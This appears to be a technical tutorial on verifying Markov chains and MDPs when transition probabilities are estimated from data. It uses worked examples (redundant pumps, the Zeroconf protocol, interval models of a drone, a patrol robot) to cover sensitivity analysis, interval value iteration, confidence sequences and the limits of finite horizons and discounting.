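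For continuous quantities, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) allows for error in the whole distribution rather than in individual transitions. The method enlarges the set of failures by a margin and estimates the probability of landing in the enlarged set. Its relative simulation error goes to zero as the event becomes rarer, but the result still depends on how far the engineer thinks the estimated distribution may be from the true one.

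### Failures that the model leaves out

All these methods assume that the model contains every route to failure. Suppose a burst pipe can flood the pump room and stop all three pumps at once, with probability one in 100 million per attempt. The plant would then lose cooling 11 times as often as the model predicts. Neither bench-testing the pumps nor importance sampling can reveal this route, because bench tests don't involve the pipe and the altered chain includes only moves that are in the model.

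As with the two rare exits, an engineer who knew a lower limit on the transition probabilities could work out how long to look for missing transitions. But here even an overlooked route to failure with probability one in a billion would double the risk, and ruling it out with 95% confidence takes three billion attempts without a failure.

Some methods combine prior knowledge with the fact that no failures have been observed. In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues learn ranges for the rates of events and use them in an interval model of the robot. Their project page, *Robust Bayesian Verification*, describes a separate estimator for events that have happened once or never, such as a catastrophic failure. This estimator needs only partial prior knowledge of the rate and can give a useful range where plain counting gives zero,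 but someone must first have thought of the event.

### Common causes

The pumps can also share a cause of failure, which makes the product of their failure probabilities far too low as an estimate of the chance that all three fail. Suppose a blocked water intake shared by all three causes 1% of each pump's failures. Each pump still fails with probability 0.001, so separate tests give the right probability for each one. But the plant loses cooling in one out of 100,000 attempts, 10,000 times as often as the model predicts.

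Shared conditions are enough to cause this problem. Suppose each pump fails with probability 0.05 on very cold days, which make up 1% of the year, and with probability 0.0005 on all other days. Each pump's average failure probability is still about 0.001, and on any given day the pumps fail independently. But all three fail in about 1.25 attempts per million, over 1,000 times the predicted rate, and nearly always on a cold day.

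In the Markov chain, the error is in the row for the state in which pump 1 has just failed. The model gives pump 2 a 0.001 probability of failing from there, but the true probability is 0.025 because the day is usually cold when pump 1 fails. This error can show up in records of real attempts much sooner than a loss of cooling does. In a million attempts, pump 1 fails about 1,000 times, and pump 2 then fails about 25 times instead of the one time the model predicts. Over the same attempts, the plant will probably lose cooling once or not at all.

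The blocked intake is harder to detect in this way because it causes only about one in 300 failure events. Reliability engineers describe such causes with alpha factors, the shares of failure events that affect exactly one redundant component, exactly two, and so on. Estimating a share of one in 300 with a relative error of about 20% takes about 7,500 failure events, far more than one plant is likely to have. Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, therefore provides general starting estimates that analysts can update with a plant's own data.

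## The Zeroconf address protocol: parametric model checking and derivatives

The Zeroconf protocol lets a device join a local network without anyone assigning it an address. The device picks an address at random and sends up to n messages, called probes, to ask whether another device already has it. It picks again if a reply arrives and keeps the address if all n probes go unanswered. This causes a collision if another device has the address but all its replies were lost.

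Let q be the chance that a randomly picked address is taken, and p the chance that a probe or its reply gets lost. The device picks a taken address with probability q. Then either all n replies get lost, with probability pⁿ, or one arrives and the device starts again. The probability x of a collision therefore satisfies

x = q(pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)x)

which gives

x = qpⁿ/(1 − q(1 − pⁿ))

With q = 0.5 and four probes, increasing p by 10%, from 0.10 to 0.11, increases the collision probability by 46%, from 0.000100 to 0.000146.

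The odds of a collision, x/(1 − x), equal pⁿ × q/(1 − q), so when n = 4, multiplying p by 1.1 multiplies the odds by 1.1⁴, or 1.46. For small errors, the relative error in x is n(1 − x) times the relative error in p, and this factor is nearly n when collisions are rare. The errors can't cancel because the engineer measures one loss rate and uses it n times, as with the test of one pump whose result was used for all three.

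Sending more probes makes collisions rarer but makes their probability harder to predict. With eight probes, the collision probability is about one in 100 million, and raising p from 0.10 to 0.11 more than doubles it.

About 100 of 1,000 test messages are lost, which gives the estimate of p a relative standard error of 9.5%. With four probes, the relative standard error of the collision probability is about 38%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 14,400 messages.

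### Parametric model checking

Parametric model checking keeps p and q as symbols and computes a formula for the answer. In *Asymptotic Perturbation Bounds for Probabilistic Model Checking with Empirically Determined Probability Parameters*, Su, Feng and colleagues describe a method by Conrado Daws that treats the chain as an automaton, finds a regular expression for all the paths to the target, and then evaluates it as a formula.

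The conversion removes one state at a time. To remove state s, the program replaces every route from a state u through s to a state v with a direct move of probability

P(u,s) × P(s,v)/(1 − P(s,s))

where dividing by 1 − P(s,s) allows for any number of steps spent waiting in s. If a direct move from u to v already exists, the program adds the two probabilities.

Removing the fourth probe's state from the four-probe model leaves the third probe's state with a probability p² of moving to a collision and 1 − p² of returning to the start. After the other three probe states are also removed, the start state moves to a collision with probability qp⁴ and returns to itself with probability q(1 − p⁴). Dividing qp⁴ by 1 − q(1 − p⁴) gives the formula above.

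The result is always a rational function, which an engineer can evaluate at new values of p and q with very little computation.

However, the function can be enormous. By the tree formula from the random-walk case, its denominator has one term for every loop-free drawing of arrows, and these terms don't combine if every transition has its own parameter. For ten undecided states that can all move to each other and to two outcomes, the denominator then has about 10 billion terms.

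Daws's method doesn't have to multiply everything out, but Su and colleagues give a worst-case length on the order of m^(log m) for m states. With 1,000 states and a base-2 logarithm, that is about 10³⁰. They say a later tool, PARAM, is faster in most practical cases but has the same worst case. Even when the function is known, finding its highest value over a range of parameters can be very hard, because maximizing a general polynomial is NP-hard.

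### One linear system per parameter

An engineer who only wants to know the effect of small errors doesn't need the whole function. The derivatives at the estimated parameter values are enough. Differentiating x = Qx + b with respect to one parameter, and writing a prime for each derivative, gives

(I − Q)x′ = Q′x + b′

The model checker has already computed x, and Q′ and b′ can be read directly from the model. The only remaining step is to solve one linear system per parameter, with the same matrix I − Q.

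Multiplying by the inverse of I − Q gives expected visits times what is at stake, as in the error identity. For Zeroconf with q = 0.5 and p = 0.10, the derivative with respect to p is the sum of four products:

| Probe | Expected visits | Extra chance of a collision if the reply gets lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
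| Fourth | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The derivative of the collision probability with respect to p is 0.004, so raising p by 0.01 should add about 0.00004 to that probability. The true increase is 0.000046. The worst-case bound, ε/2 times the expected number of visits to the probe states, is 0.011, about 240 times the true increase.

All four products are equal, so if each probe had its own loss rate, the engineer should measure all four with the same number of samples, even though real devices send the fourth probe a thousand times less often than the first.

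A further shortcut applies if the engineer needs the answer from only one starting state. The expected visits from that state are the same for every parameter, so the engineer can find them by solving a single linear system. Each derivative is then a sum of products like the one in the table.

### Condition numbers and exact bounds

Su and Rosenblum turn these derivatives into a condition number for each row. They differentiate the answer with respect to each probability in the row, subtract the smallest derivative from the largest, and halve the result. Halving is necessary because moving probability d from one next state to another creates a row error of 2d.

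Su and Rosenblum tested condition numbers on Zeroconf with q = 0.2, p = 0.25 and four probes. The probability of avoiding a collision was 0.999024, and the condition number was 0.0078. Raising p to 0.253, a row error of 0.006, lowered the probability by 0.000048, compared with the 0.000047 predicted using the condition number. They conclude that condition numbers predict such changes adequately, although not rigorously.

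The protocol is more sensitive to errors than its condition number of 0.0078 suggests. The probability of a collision is only 0.00098, and this 1.2% rise in p makes it 4.9% higher.

Their other example is a frog that starts on one of four rocks at random and hops between them. The probability that it reaches rock 4 without landing on rock 3 is 0.5, and the condition number for the hops from rock 1 is 0.3125. A row error of 0.004 can therefore change the probability by up to 0.00125. Moving probability 0.002 from rock 3 to rock 4 produces exactly this change. Taking 0.001 from each of rocks 1 and 2 and giving 0.001 to each of rocks 3 and 4 has the same row error but changes nothing, because the frog succeeds half the time from rocks 1 and 2, and the moved probability is split equally between failure at rock 3 and success at rock 4.

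Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish two types of bound in *Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains*. An exact bound is the highest or lowest reachability probability among all chains within a given distance of the model. An asymptotic bound is a simpler formula that approaches the exact bound as the distance shrinks to zero. The condition number gives a linear asymptotic bound, and adding a second-order term gives a quadratic one. Both types cover only errors that neither add nor remove transitions.

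How hard an exact bound is to compute depends on how the engineer measures distance. If each row has its own error limit, linear programming finds the worst case in polynomial time. If a single limit covers the total error over all rows, the worst way to divide that error among the rows can involve square roots. Chen and colleagues show that this second problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given whole number. Nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for that when they wrote.

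The linear bound is easy to compute in both situations. If each row has its own error limit, the engineer adds the condition numbers of all the rows. If the limit is on the total error, the engineer uses only the largest condition number. For Zeroconf with q = 0.5 and p = 0.10, each probe's row has a condition number of 0.0005. With an error of 0.02 in every probe's row, the linear bound is 0.00004 and the exact bound is 0.000046. With a total error of 0.02, the linear bound is 0.00001 and the exact bound is 0.0000104.

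### When the linear estimate misleads

A linear estimate replaces a curve with its tangent. The next table starts from p = 0.10 and gives the number of collisions per million attempts to join the network:

| True p | True number | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 24 | −20 | 34 |
| 0.11 | 146 | 140 | 146 |
| 0.15 | 506 | 300 | 450 |
| 0.20 | 1,597 | 500 | 1,100 |

The linear estimate is too low whether p rises or falls, because p⁴ curves upwards and its tangent lies below it. At p = 0.07 the estimate is negative. In a safety check, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because an unsafe system could pass.

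Su and colleagues found the same pattern in their own Zeroconf experiment. When the loss rate rose from 0.100 to 0.105, collisions per million rose by 43.5, compared with a linear estimate of 40.0 and a quadratic estimate of 44.2. When the rate fell to 0.095, collisions per million fell by 36.7, compared with a linear estimate of 40.0 and a quadratic estimate of 35.7. Quadratic bounds are more accurate, but computing them can take time exponential in the number of parameters unless the model meets conditions that simplify the calculation.

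They also use the derivative to find how accurately an engineer must measure a parameter. To keep the collision probability within 0.00001 of 0.0001, p must be accurate to within about 0.0025, which is 0.00001 divided by the derivative, 0.004. This figure is also an approximation.

For Zeroconf, the engineer can avoid the problem by using logarithms. The logarithm of the odds is linear in the logarithm of p, with slope n, so a linear estimate on this scale is exact for errors of any size. Most models don't have such a simple form. The relative bound from the random walk still applies to them if the support is known, but it is looser. When p rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the bound allows the odds to grow by a factor of 2.1, while they actually grow by a factor of 1.46.

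Derivatives are useless if the engineer sees no losses. The estimate of p is then 0, and so are the first three derivatives of p⁴. The linear and quadratic estimates of the collision probability are therefore also 0, whatever the real loss rate. Su and colleagues exclude this case by allowing only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to vary.

### When the best policy changes

In an MDP, a change in the parameters can also change which policy is best. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a cloud service recovering from a fault. The service admits a request with probability 0.7 and then either repairs the fault locally or migrates the request to a backup. Local repair succeeds with probability r, and migration is the better choice when r is low. Either action can also send the request back to be admitted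 again.

At r = 0.4, the service should repair locally, and it recovers with probability 0.397. The derivative of this probability with respect to r is 0.72, so the linear estimate for r = 0.2 is 0.25. But at r = 0.2 the service should migrate instead, and it then recovers with probability 0.409.

The best policy switches at about r = 0.34. The highest recovery probability falls by 0.45 per unit of r just below this point and rises by 0.78 per unit just above it, so it has no derivative at the switch. An engineer whose estimate of r is near 0.34 should therefore compute the derivative for both policies.

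*Probabilistic model checking of perturbed MDPs with applications to cloud computing* (2017) extends Su and Rosenblum's perturbation analysis from chains to MDPs. Its method searches the possible policies heuristically, because an MDP usually has too many to analyse one by one.

### Deciding what to measure next

The parameter with the largest derivative isn't always the best one to measure next. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a vehicle delivering a package across five types of terrain. On each type, the vehicle has an unknown probability of slipping and failing to move. The estimated probabilities give an average trip of 25.5 steps, while the true average is 21.6.

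The expected number of steps is most sensitive to slipping on terrain 4, where its derivative is 23.0, compared with 16.0 on terrain 1. But the engineer has 60 samples from terrain 4 and only 12 from terrain 1, so another sample from terrain 1 should be more informative.

To account for this, Badings and colleagues give each slipping probability an interval that narrows as the number of samples grows. They then treat the sample sizes as parameters and differentiate the worst-case trip length with respect to them. One more sample from terrain 1 lowers the worst-case length by about 2.7 steps, while one more from terrain 4 lowers it by only 0.07.

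Such a model has parameters and, for each state, an uncertainty set of the transition probabilities consistent with the data. The worst-case value is the solution of a linear program. In each state, the worst probabilities normally lie at a corner of the uncertainty set, where some of the constraints hold exactly. After a small enough change in a parameter, the same constraints still hold exactly at the worst corner. Badings and colleagues can therefore replace the linear program with a system of linear equations and differentiate those equations.

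This can fail if two next states are equally bad, because the worst corner may then not be unique, or if too many constraints meet at one corner. The derivative may not exist in these cases. The method detects them because the matrix of the linear system has no inverse.

Computing every derivative for a model with thousands of parameters requires solving thousands of these linear systems. To find only the k largest derivatives, Badings and colleagues give each parameter a weight between 0 and 1, require the weights to add up to k, and maximize the weighted sum of the derivatives. This is a single linear program, and it has an optimal solution in which the k largest derivatives have weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

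For a chain with exact probabilities, 1.28 million states and 1,000 parameters, ordinary verification took 15 minutes. Finding and computing the ten largest derivatives took 27 minutes, and computing all 1,000 would have taken about ten hours. With uncertainty sets, the largest model that could be handled had 20,000 states. Verifying it took almost six minutes, and finding the ten largest derivatives then took four seconds. At 80,000 states, verification timed out after an hour.

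The ten-hour figure is based on solving a separate linear system for each parameter. Solving just one extra system, for the expected visits to each state from the starting state, would give all 1,000 derivatives, so picking out only the k largest probably saves much less time than these figures suggest.

Badings and colleagues also tested whether derivatives help a learner choose which parameter to sample. One model was a grid with 800 states and 100 terrain types, and the other was a drone model with 4,179 states and 1,053 parameters. The learner started with 100 samples per parameter and 90% Hoeffding intervals. In each round it chose one parameter and drew 25 more samples for it on the grid, or 250 in the drone model.

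They compared four ways of choosing which parameter to sample: the largest derivative, the widest interval, an even spread over all parameters, and the largest product of expected visits and interval width. In both models, the worst-case value approached the true value fastest with the derivative rule. Unlike the derivative rule, the visits-and-width rule ignores how much the next states differ in value. The experiment assumes that the learner can sample any parameter at will, which isn't possible for a learner that has to run the whole system.

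### Fitting a polynomial to sampled answers

Chi and colleagues draw random parameter values from a chosen range, run an ordinary model checker for each, and fit a polynomial to the results, so they need neither the exact function nor its derivatives. They use a linear program to find the polynomial that minimizes λ, the largest error at the sampled values.

The result has a PAC guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ, the polynomial is within λ of the true answer for all but a fraction f of the parameter values in the range, provided that the number of samples is at least

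(2/f)(ln(1/δ) + m)

where m is the number of coefficients in the polynomial plus one. The number of states doesn't appear, although each run of the model checker takes longer for a larger model. A quadratic polynomial in two parameters has six coefficients, so 400 samples are enough for f = δ = 0.05. For the cloud service, with both the admission probability and r as parameters, λ was 0.040 for a quadratic polynomial and 0.082 for a linear one. These polynomials approximate the best policy's value directly, so the method doesn't need to find the points where the best policy switches.

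If the model is too large for an ordinary model checker, the engineer can estimate each answer by simulation, but the guarantee then has to include the simulation error. In the cloud example, simulation raised the quadratic polynomial's λ from 0.040 to 0.076.

The guarantee has two weaknesses for safety checks. The first is that the real system's parameter values may fall in the fraction f that the guarantee leaves out. When Chi and colleagues sampled 200 parameter values for the cloud service, the highest recovery probability they found was 0.856, while the true maximum, at a corner of the range, was 0.859. That difference is small, but sampling could miss the maximum by much more if the function had a narrow peak.

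The second is that λ is an absolute error, so a margin of 0.04 is useless for a collision probability of 0.0001. Fitting the logarithm of the odds would make more sense for Zeroconf.

The method also needs many samples if there are many parameters. A quadratic polynomial in 1,000 parameters has about 500,000 coefficients, so with f = δ = 0.05 the method would need 20 million runs of the model checker. A linear polynomial would need about 40,000 runs.

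Chi and colleagues add a search algorithm called DIRECT to find the worst parameter values. It repeatedly divides the parameter range into smaller boxes and explores the most promising ones. DIRECT solved fewer of the 2,997 benchmarks than their earlier optimizer, but on those that both solved, it was usually faster and often found slightly better values. Its guarantee requires a limit on how steeply the answer can change with the parameters, which can be hard to find for a complicated model.

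## An interval model built from samples: how reachability bounds widen towards 0 and 1

If no failure appears in the samples, counting gives an estimated failure probability of 0. A confidence interval is safer because its upper limit stays above 0. An interval model gives each transition probability an interval instead of a single number, and a verifier computes the lowest and highest reachability probabilities that the intervals allow.

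Suppose an engineer samples the controller's "working" state 10,000 times and sees no failure. If the failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. The 95% interval for the failure rate therefore runs from 0 to 0.0003. The lower bound on the chance of failing is 0 for every horizon, and the upper bound over H steps is 1 − 0.05^(H/10,000):

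| Horizon | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | 3% |
| 1,000 steps | 26% |
| 3,300 steps | 63% |
| 10,000 steps | 95% |
| Unbounded | 100% |

With n samples and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate per step is about 3/n. A controller with that rate lasts n/3 steps on average, so the bound is of little use once the horizon H exceeds about n/3.

This rule assumes an interval suited to rare events. For the same data, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.012, which already puts the bound at 71% at 100 steps. Over an unbounded horizon, a better interval doesn't help, because no finite sample can rule out an extremely rare failure unless the engineer knows the support or a minimum transition probability.

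### Interval value iteration

The standard algorithm imagines an adversary who picks the worst row of transition probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose the drone keeps flying with probability 0.88 to 0.92, crashes with probability 0.01 to 0.03 and lands with probability 0.06 to 0.10. To find the highest chance of a crash, the program gives "crashed" the value 1 and the other states the value 0. It then repeats these steps for each undecided state:

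1. Order the possible next states by value, highest first.
2. Give each next state its lower limit.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each next state to its upper limit before moving on.
4. Replace the state's value with the average value of its next states under this row.

For the drone, the lower limits add up to 0.95, which leaves 0.05 to distribute. We add 0.02 to crashing, which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 0.03 to flying. The worst row is therefore 0.91 for flying, 0.03 for crashing and 0.06 for landing. The value of "flying" after k rounds is the highest chance of a crash within k minutes. It rises from 0 to 0.03, then to 0.057, and approaches 0.03/0.09 = 0.33. Reversing the order in which we distribute the 0.05 gives the lowest chance of ever crashing, 0.09. The true value of 0.2 lies between these bounds.

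In an MDP, the program repeats the calculation for every action and keeps the best one. When the state to be reached is a goal, this produces a policy and a success probability that the policy achieves no matter what the adversary does.

Sorting the next states saves a lot of work because it avoids checking every corner of the set of permitted rows. The worst row is always a corner, and Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that the set can have exponentially many corners. If a state has 21 possible next states, each with an interval from 0.5/21 to 1.5/21, the set has about 3.9 million corners.

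*Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* gives a different algorithm for chains whose rows are known only to lie in convex sets, such as intervals. It solves the usual linear equations for one permitted chain, uses the resulting values to pick the worst row in every state, and solves again. Starting from the drone's true row, it finds the highest crash probability at the second solve, while value iteration takes 62 rounds to get within 0.001 of that probability. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm needed far fewer iterations than its worst-case limit.

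### When a lower limit is zero

The samples contain no controller failures, so the interval for the failure probability has a lower bound of 0. The adversary can choose 0, which removes the failure transition, so the controller never fails. With any positive failure probability, it is certain to fail eventually.

Allowing p = 0 also causes trouble for value iteration. The lowest chance x of ever failing is the minimum of p + (1 − p)x over the permitted values of p. The minimum is at p = 0, where the equation becomes x = x, which every number from 0 to 1 solves. Value iteration from 0 stays at 0, which is correct. But programs often run a second iteration downwards from 1 to check how close they are to the answer, and that iteration stays at 1.

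A search backwards from the target finds the states whose lowest probability of reaching it is 0. Starting with the target, the search repeatedly adds every state that has a positive chance of moving into the set found so far, whichever row the adversary picks. From each state left over, some permitted chain can never reach the target, so the lowest probability is 0. Fixing those values at 0 gives the equation for the lowest probability exactly one solution.

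For the highest probability, the equation can still have many solutions. The paper on imprecise chains gives an example in which a state may either wait forever or leave, with a slightly lower chance of going to the target than to a dead end. The highest probability of reaching the target is 1/2, but every number from 1/2 to 1 solves the equation because waiting leaves any value unchanged. The paper's algorithm therefore starts from a chain that includes every permitted transition and changes a state's row only if the new row is strictly better. Otherwise, the algorithm could respond to a tie by making the state wait forever and lose its path to the target.

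Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which the upper value stays at 1 while the lower value settles at 0.1. They multiply the upper value by a factor slightly below 1 in each round, which makes the two values converge but introduces a small error.

Some intervals include zero only because they were computed with a loose bound. For a drone that crashed 15 times in 1,000 minutes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a crash probability of 0 to 0.058, so the adversary could remove the crash transition even though the engineer has seen it 15 times. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is about 0.008 to 0.025, which excludes zero.

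### Checking temporal-logic formulas

To check an LTL formula, a verifier combines the model with an automaton, as in the two-coin example. A deterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than an equivalent nondeterministic one. In ordinary MDPs, some nondeterministic automata, called good-for-MDPs automata, still give the right probability.

Bahmani and colleagues show that these automata also work for interval models in which every interval either has a positive lower limit or is exactly zero. They call such models stable. The adversary can change the probabilities in a stable model but not which transitions exist. The verifier can therefore find the states that satisfy the formula with probability 1 as it would in an ordinary MDP, then compute the probability of reaching them.

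If an interval runs from zero to a positive number, the problem is more like a two-player game. The automaton must then be "good for games", meaning that it can make each guess from the past alone, whatever the opponent does next. Reducing the problem to reachability can also give the wrong answer. In one example, action b leads to certain success with probability 1/3 and to failure otherwise. Under action a, the adversary can keep sending the system back to the same state, so it may never reach certain success. But returning there forever satisfies the formula, so the adversary can cause failure only by letting the system leave. Always taking action a therefore guarantees a success probability of at least 2/3.

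The algorithms were tested on stable models of a drone and a spacecraft, the largest with 14.9 million transitions. One algorithm fixes the adversary's rows, finds the best policy against them and then updates the rows by sorting. On a model with 1,600 states, it settled after about five rounds.

They argue that models learned by reinforcement learning are naturally stable because every observed transition has a positive probability. This is true only if the modeller leaves out every transition that hasn't been observed. Adding the controller's unseen failure, with its interval from 0 to 0.0003, makes the model unstable. Leaving it out makes verification easier but removes the failure the engineer is worried about.

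### Independent choices in every state

The bounds can be much wider than the data justify because the adversary chooses each state's row independently. Suppose a machine repeats a cycle of 100 stages, and the engineer samples each stage 10,000 times without seeing a failure. For all 100 intervals to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs an upper limit of about 0.00076, instead of the 0.0003 that would be enough for a single interval. The interval model then gives an upper bound of 53% on the chance of failing within ten cycles.

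The same data support an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance of failing within ten cycles. If the machine completes a cycle with probability s, all million samples are free of failures with probability s^10,000. With 95% confidence, s^10,000 is at least 0.05, so the chance of completing ten cycles, s^10, is at least 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.997.

The interval model allows all 100 stages to have their highest failure rates at once, although a machine with those rates would have failed about 760 times in the million samples. Interval value iteration can't take this total into account because it picks the row for each state separately.

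### Choosing anew at each step

The adversary can also be allowed to pick a different row on each visit to the same state. De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time*, let the choice depend on the whole history of the run. They show that working backwards from the last step gives the exact bounds in time linear in the number of steps, whereas trying every combination of choices generally takes exponential time.

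For unbounded reachability, this freedom makes no difference. The number of steps left is always unlimited, so a row that is worst on one visit is worst on every visit.

With a finite horizon, the worst row can depend on the time left. Suppose the drone's row can be the one for slow flight, the one for fast flight or any mixture of the two. If the row stays the same throughout the flight, the chance of crashing within ten minutes is at most 13.4%. An adversary who can change the row during the flight can raise this to 14.1% by flying slowly for the first five minutes and fast for the last five.

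The difference can be much larger for the probability of being in a given state at one exact step. The paper on imprecise chains has an example with three states. State 1 moves to state 3 with probability q and to state 2 otherwise, state 2 always moves to state 3, and state 3 always returns to state 1. Nothing is known about q. If q is fixed, a run from state 1 is in state 3 after exactly five steps with probability q³ + (1 − q)², which is at least about 0.37. An adversary who picks a new q at each visit to state 1 can make this probability 0 by sending the run to state 3 and back twice, then to state 2.

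Whether to allow new choices depends on the system. A machine's transition probabilities change as it wears out, so bounds based on a fixed row might not hold. For a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, new choices only make the bounds wider than necessary.

### Cells that never become fine enough

If a system has continuous states, such as temperatures, a verifier usually cuts the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state. The chance of moving to another cell depends on where in the current cell the system is, so the model needs an interval even if the engineer knows the system exactly. More data can't narrow this interval, and Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) prove in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that smaller cells sometimes don't narrow it either.

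A common construction divides the system's states into cells and the possible random disturbances into groups of known probability. For each cell and each group, the program computes a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in one step later. The lower limit on the probability of moving to a given cell is the total probability of the groups whose reachable sets lie entirely inside it. The upper limit is the total for the groups whose reachable sets overlap it.

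Suppose each step stretches a cell to 1.5 times its width and then shifts it by a random amount. Half the shifts put the whole stretched cell inside the goal region, and the other half put it outside. The true chance of reaching the goal in one step is therefore 1/2.

A stretched cell never fits inside a single cell, so every lower limit is 0. Each reachable set in the goal overlaps at least two goal cells, so its probability counts towards at least two upper limits, and the upper limits of the goal cells add up to at least 1. The upper limits of the cells outside the goal also add up to at least 1. The adversary can therefore put all the probability in the goal or none of it, which makes the reachability bounds 0 and 1. Halving the size of the cells also halves the size of the stretched cells, which still overlap at least two of the new cells, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1 however fine the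 grid is.

The proof covers only this construction on a uniform grid. Gracia and Lahijanian expect the same problem on uneven grids, but they don't claim that every interval model has it. For some simpler systems, such as linear ones with Gaussian noise, other methods find the tightest possible intervals, and the bounds then converge to the true probability.

### Alternatives to separate intervals

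In the stretching example, the adversary has too much freedom because separate intervals omit the constraint that half of the probability must land somewhere in the goal. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) proposes two models that keep this kind of information.

A multi-interval model adds limits on the total probability of entering a group of cells. In an example with six regions, ordinary intervals allow the system to avoid both regions 5 and 6, although it really enters one of them with probability at least 1/5. Adding a limit on the pair raises the lower bound on the probability of entering one of them from 0 to 1/5. But finding the worst row then requires solving a linear program, because sorting no longer works.

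A set-valued model fixes the probability of each group of disturbances and lets the adversary choose only among the cells that overlap the group's reachable set. In the stretching example, half of the probability must then land in the goal and half outside it, so both bounds are 1/2. The worst case is also easy to compute, because the program only has to take the lowest value among the cells available to each group and average these values, weighted by the groups' probabilities.

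Both models give tighter bounds than ordinary intervals on the same cells. The set-valued model is always at least as tight as the multi-interval one, whichever groups of cells the engineer picks. In the 2025 experiments, the set-valued model also balanced tightness, memory and running time well, so it seems the better choice when the engineer can compute reachable sets.

The 2026 paper proves that the set-valued bounds converge to the true probability over any finite horizon as the cells and disturbance groups shrink. The proof assumes limits on how much one step can stretch distances and on how concentrated the next state's distribution can be. The paper also compares the models on a problem where a controller has 20 steps to bring a temperature into a target range. After eight refinements, with 1,280 cells, the gap between the set-valued bounds was at most two percentage points, but the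 gap for the interval model didn't narrow with refinement.

### Confidence sequences

More data reduces sampling error. The intervals mentioned in the waiting-state case form a confidence sequence, which means they stay valid however long the engineer keeps sampling.

A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted error among the checks, for example by giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the checks are evenly spaced, the permitted error falls so fast under this schedule that the interval widths never approach zero. Giving the ith check a share proportional to 1/i² avoids the problem.

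The better methods test every possible transition probability q as the data arrive. The score for q is the probability of the data under a prediction that the program updates after each sample, divided by the probability of the same data under q. If q is the true value, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. The program therefore rejects q once the score passes 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval at every sample size.

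For the controller, suppose the program starts by treating all values of the failure rate q as equally likely. After 10,000 samples without a failure, the score for q is 1/(10,001 × (1 − q)^10,000), which exceeds 20 when q is above 0.0012. This upper limit is about four times the 0.0003 from a single check, and it raises the bound on the probability of failure within 1,000 steps from 26% to 70%.

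On benchmark MDPs, better statistical methods more than made up for this drawback. Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 models. On average, their own best method needed 1.3 times as many samples as the most efficient method for each model, while a corrected version of the 2019 algorithm from *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* needed 50 times as many.

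The 2019 algorithm is a weak baseline, though. A version of it with Clopper–Pearson intervals and the 1/i² schedule needed only 5.9 times as many samples as the best method, so better intervals and a better schedule account for much of the factor of 50. An engineer can adopt both without using confidence sequences.

The method that scored 1.3 tests whole rows against the data, instead of using a separate interval for each transition, and searches for the worst average value among the rows it hasn't rejected. This excludes rows in which every probability is at the edge of its interval, which are very unlikely given the data. In some tests on single rows, its bounds were even tighter than those from Clopper–Pearson intervals computed for one fixed sample size.

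## A robot with an endless task: finite horizons and discounting as ways to bound error

An engineer has to use a learned model to choose a policy for a patrol robot that must never enter a forbidden zone. Because the task has no time limit, an interval model learned from data with no failures may put the chance of eventual failure anywhere between 0 and 1. Engineers usually answer an easier question instead. They judge each policy by its chance of entering the zone within H steps, or they discount, so that a failure on step t counts as γ^(t−1) of a failure, for some γ below 1.

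Discounting has the same effect as ending the patrol with probability 1 − γ after each step, so the discounted value is the chance that the robot enters the zone before the patrol ends. The average patrol lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

### One tolerance for every model

For the H-step question, a row error of ε changes the answer by at most Hε/2, as with the leaking controller. With discounting, the average length of the patrol replaces H, and the bound is ε/(2(1 − γ)). With H = 1,000 or γ = 0.999, a row error of 0.00002 keeps the answer within 0.01 of the true value in every chain, even if the model lacks some transitions. This property is called uniform continuity. The unbounded probability lacks it even when the engineer knows which transitions are possible, because the tolerance for row error shrinks as exits from a waiting state become rarer.

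### Two policies that change places

Suppose policy A takes the robot past the zone only on the first step, so the probability of entering it is 0.1 on that step and 0 afterwards. Under policy B, the robot enters the zone with probability 0.0001 on every step, forever.

| Length of patrol | A fails | B fails, fixed length | B fails, random length with this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
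| 1,000 steps | 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 10% | 63% | 50% |
| 100,000 steps | 10% | 99.995% | 91% |
| Endless | 10% | 100% | 100% |

With γ = 0.999, the discounted failure values are 0.100 for A and 0.091 for B. B therefore ranks as safer, although it is certain to fail eventually and A has a 90% chance of never failing. The table uses the true probabilities, so this ranking involves no estimation error.

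A becomes the better policy at H = 1,054, or once the average random patrol exceeds 1,111 steps. If B failed with probability one in a billion per step, the average patrol would have to exceed 111 million steps for A to be better. So no single γ ranks every pair of policies correctly. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a general theorem that, in reinforcement learning, no translation of reachability into discounted reward guarantees that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

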